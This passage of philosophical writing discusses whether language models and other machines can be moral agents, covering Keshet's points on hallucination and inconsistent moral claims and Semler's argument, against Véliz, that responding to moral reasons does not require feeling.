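Of the two requirements, intrinsic intentionality excludes few animals, since a dog's perception of a cat presumably doesn't need an interpreter. Self-attribution excludes babies and probably most animals, and it is doubtful that an adult who locks the front door absent-mindedly meets it. This is roughly what we want for moral responsibility, since we don't blame babies. But self-attribution is too strict a condition for being guided by reasons, because the cat that avoids its flap would fail it.

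Keshet mentions two kinds of error. Models that process images often hallucinate because they rely too heavily on text, which he takes as a sign that their words are poorly connected to the world. A model may also say in one conversation that people ought to keep promises and justify breaking them in another, without treating either view as binding. His main argument doesn't depend on these errors, though. If a model described every picture correctly and always defended promises, he could still say that it had learned more reliable patterns of words and was committed to none of them. Similarly, true statements alone don't answer Borg's complaint that models aim at what is convincing rather than what is true.

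### Moral reasons without feeling

Another objection is that a machine which feels nothing can't respond to moral reasons. The philosopher Carissa Véliz calls algorithms "moral zombies". She thinks a moral agent has to "feel the pull" of the reasons that move it and have some sense of what pleasure and pain are, though it need not have felt every kind of pain.

Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, disagrees that moral agency requires consciousness, meaning subjective experience such as the feeling of pain. Semler accepts that a moral agent needs information to be available for memory and reasoning, but does not count that as consciousness in this sense. Semler divides responsiveness to moral reasons into three capacities and asks whether any of them requires experience.

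Suppose Aleks can take a quick route home that would injure a bystander or a longer route that would hurt nobody. To take the longer route for that reason, he has to notice that the injury is morally relevant, treat it as counting against the quick route, and be able to change his decision because of it. Semler argues that a being without feelings could do all three. It could learn that someone was in pain from a description or from signs in the person's nervous system. If it believed that avoiding harm was right and wanted to do what was right, it could take the longer route for that reason.

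Semler accepts that feelings help people notice moral problems and act quickly, but points out that feelings also mislead, as when fear or self-interest makes it harder to do the right thing. People can understand the moral importance of experiences they haven't had. Someone who has never been a refugee can see why it matters that another person is one, and we don't need to know what an octopus's pain is like to see that hurting one is wrong.

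These examples don't fully answer Véliz, because the people in them have all felt *something*. She can say that their own pain gave them the basic idea, which they then extended to refugees and octopuses. Semler acknowledges this, and also that the claim about beings without any experience is partly speculative, since no such being with moral understanding exists. But Semler replies that Véliz needs to explain why it isn't enough to know that pain is bad and how it affects those who feel it. A being that had never felt anything could hurt someone, explain why this was wrong, and offer compensation. It isn't obvious how having a toothache once would improve its grasp of the reason.

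Some philosophers think a moral agent must share other people's feelings, not just have a basic sense of pain. They cite psychopaths, who are often good at working out what others feel but share little of it. Semler replies that psychopaths may be moral agents who behave badly, or may have other problems with self-control. Véliz's weaker requirement avoids this dispute because psychopaths feel pain themselves. It also doesn't exclude animals that feel pain, though they may lack other things that moral agency requires.

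On Véliz's view, moral reasons would not guide a machine without feelings even if its moral judgements were faultless. Mistakes are relevant on Semler's view, because a machine can be good or bad at noticing that a bystander will get hurt and at changing what it does in response. Semler doesn't claim that any existing system has these capacities to the degree that moral agency requires, and says that simple chatbots do not.
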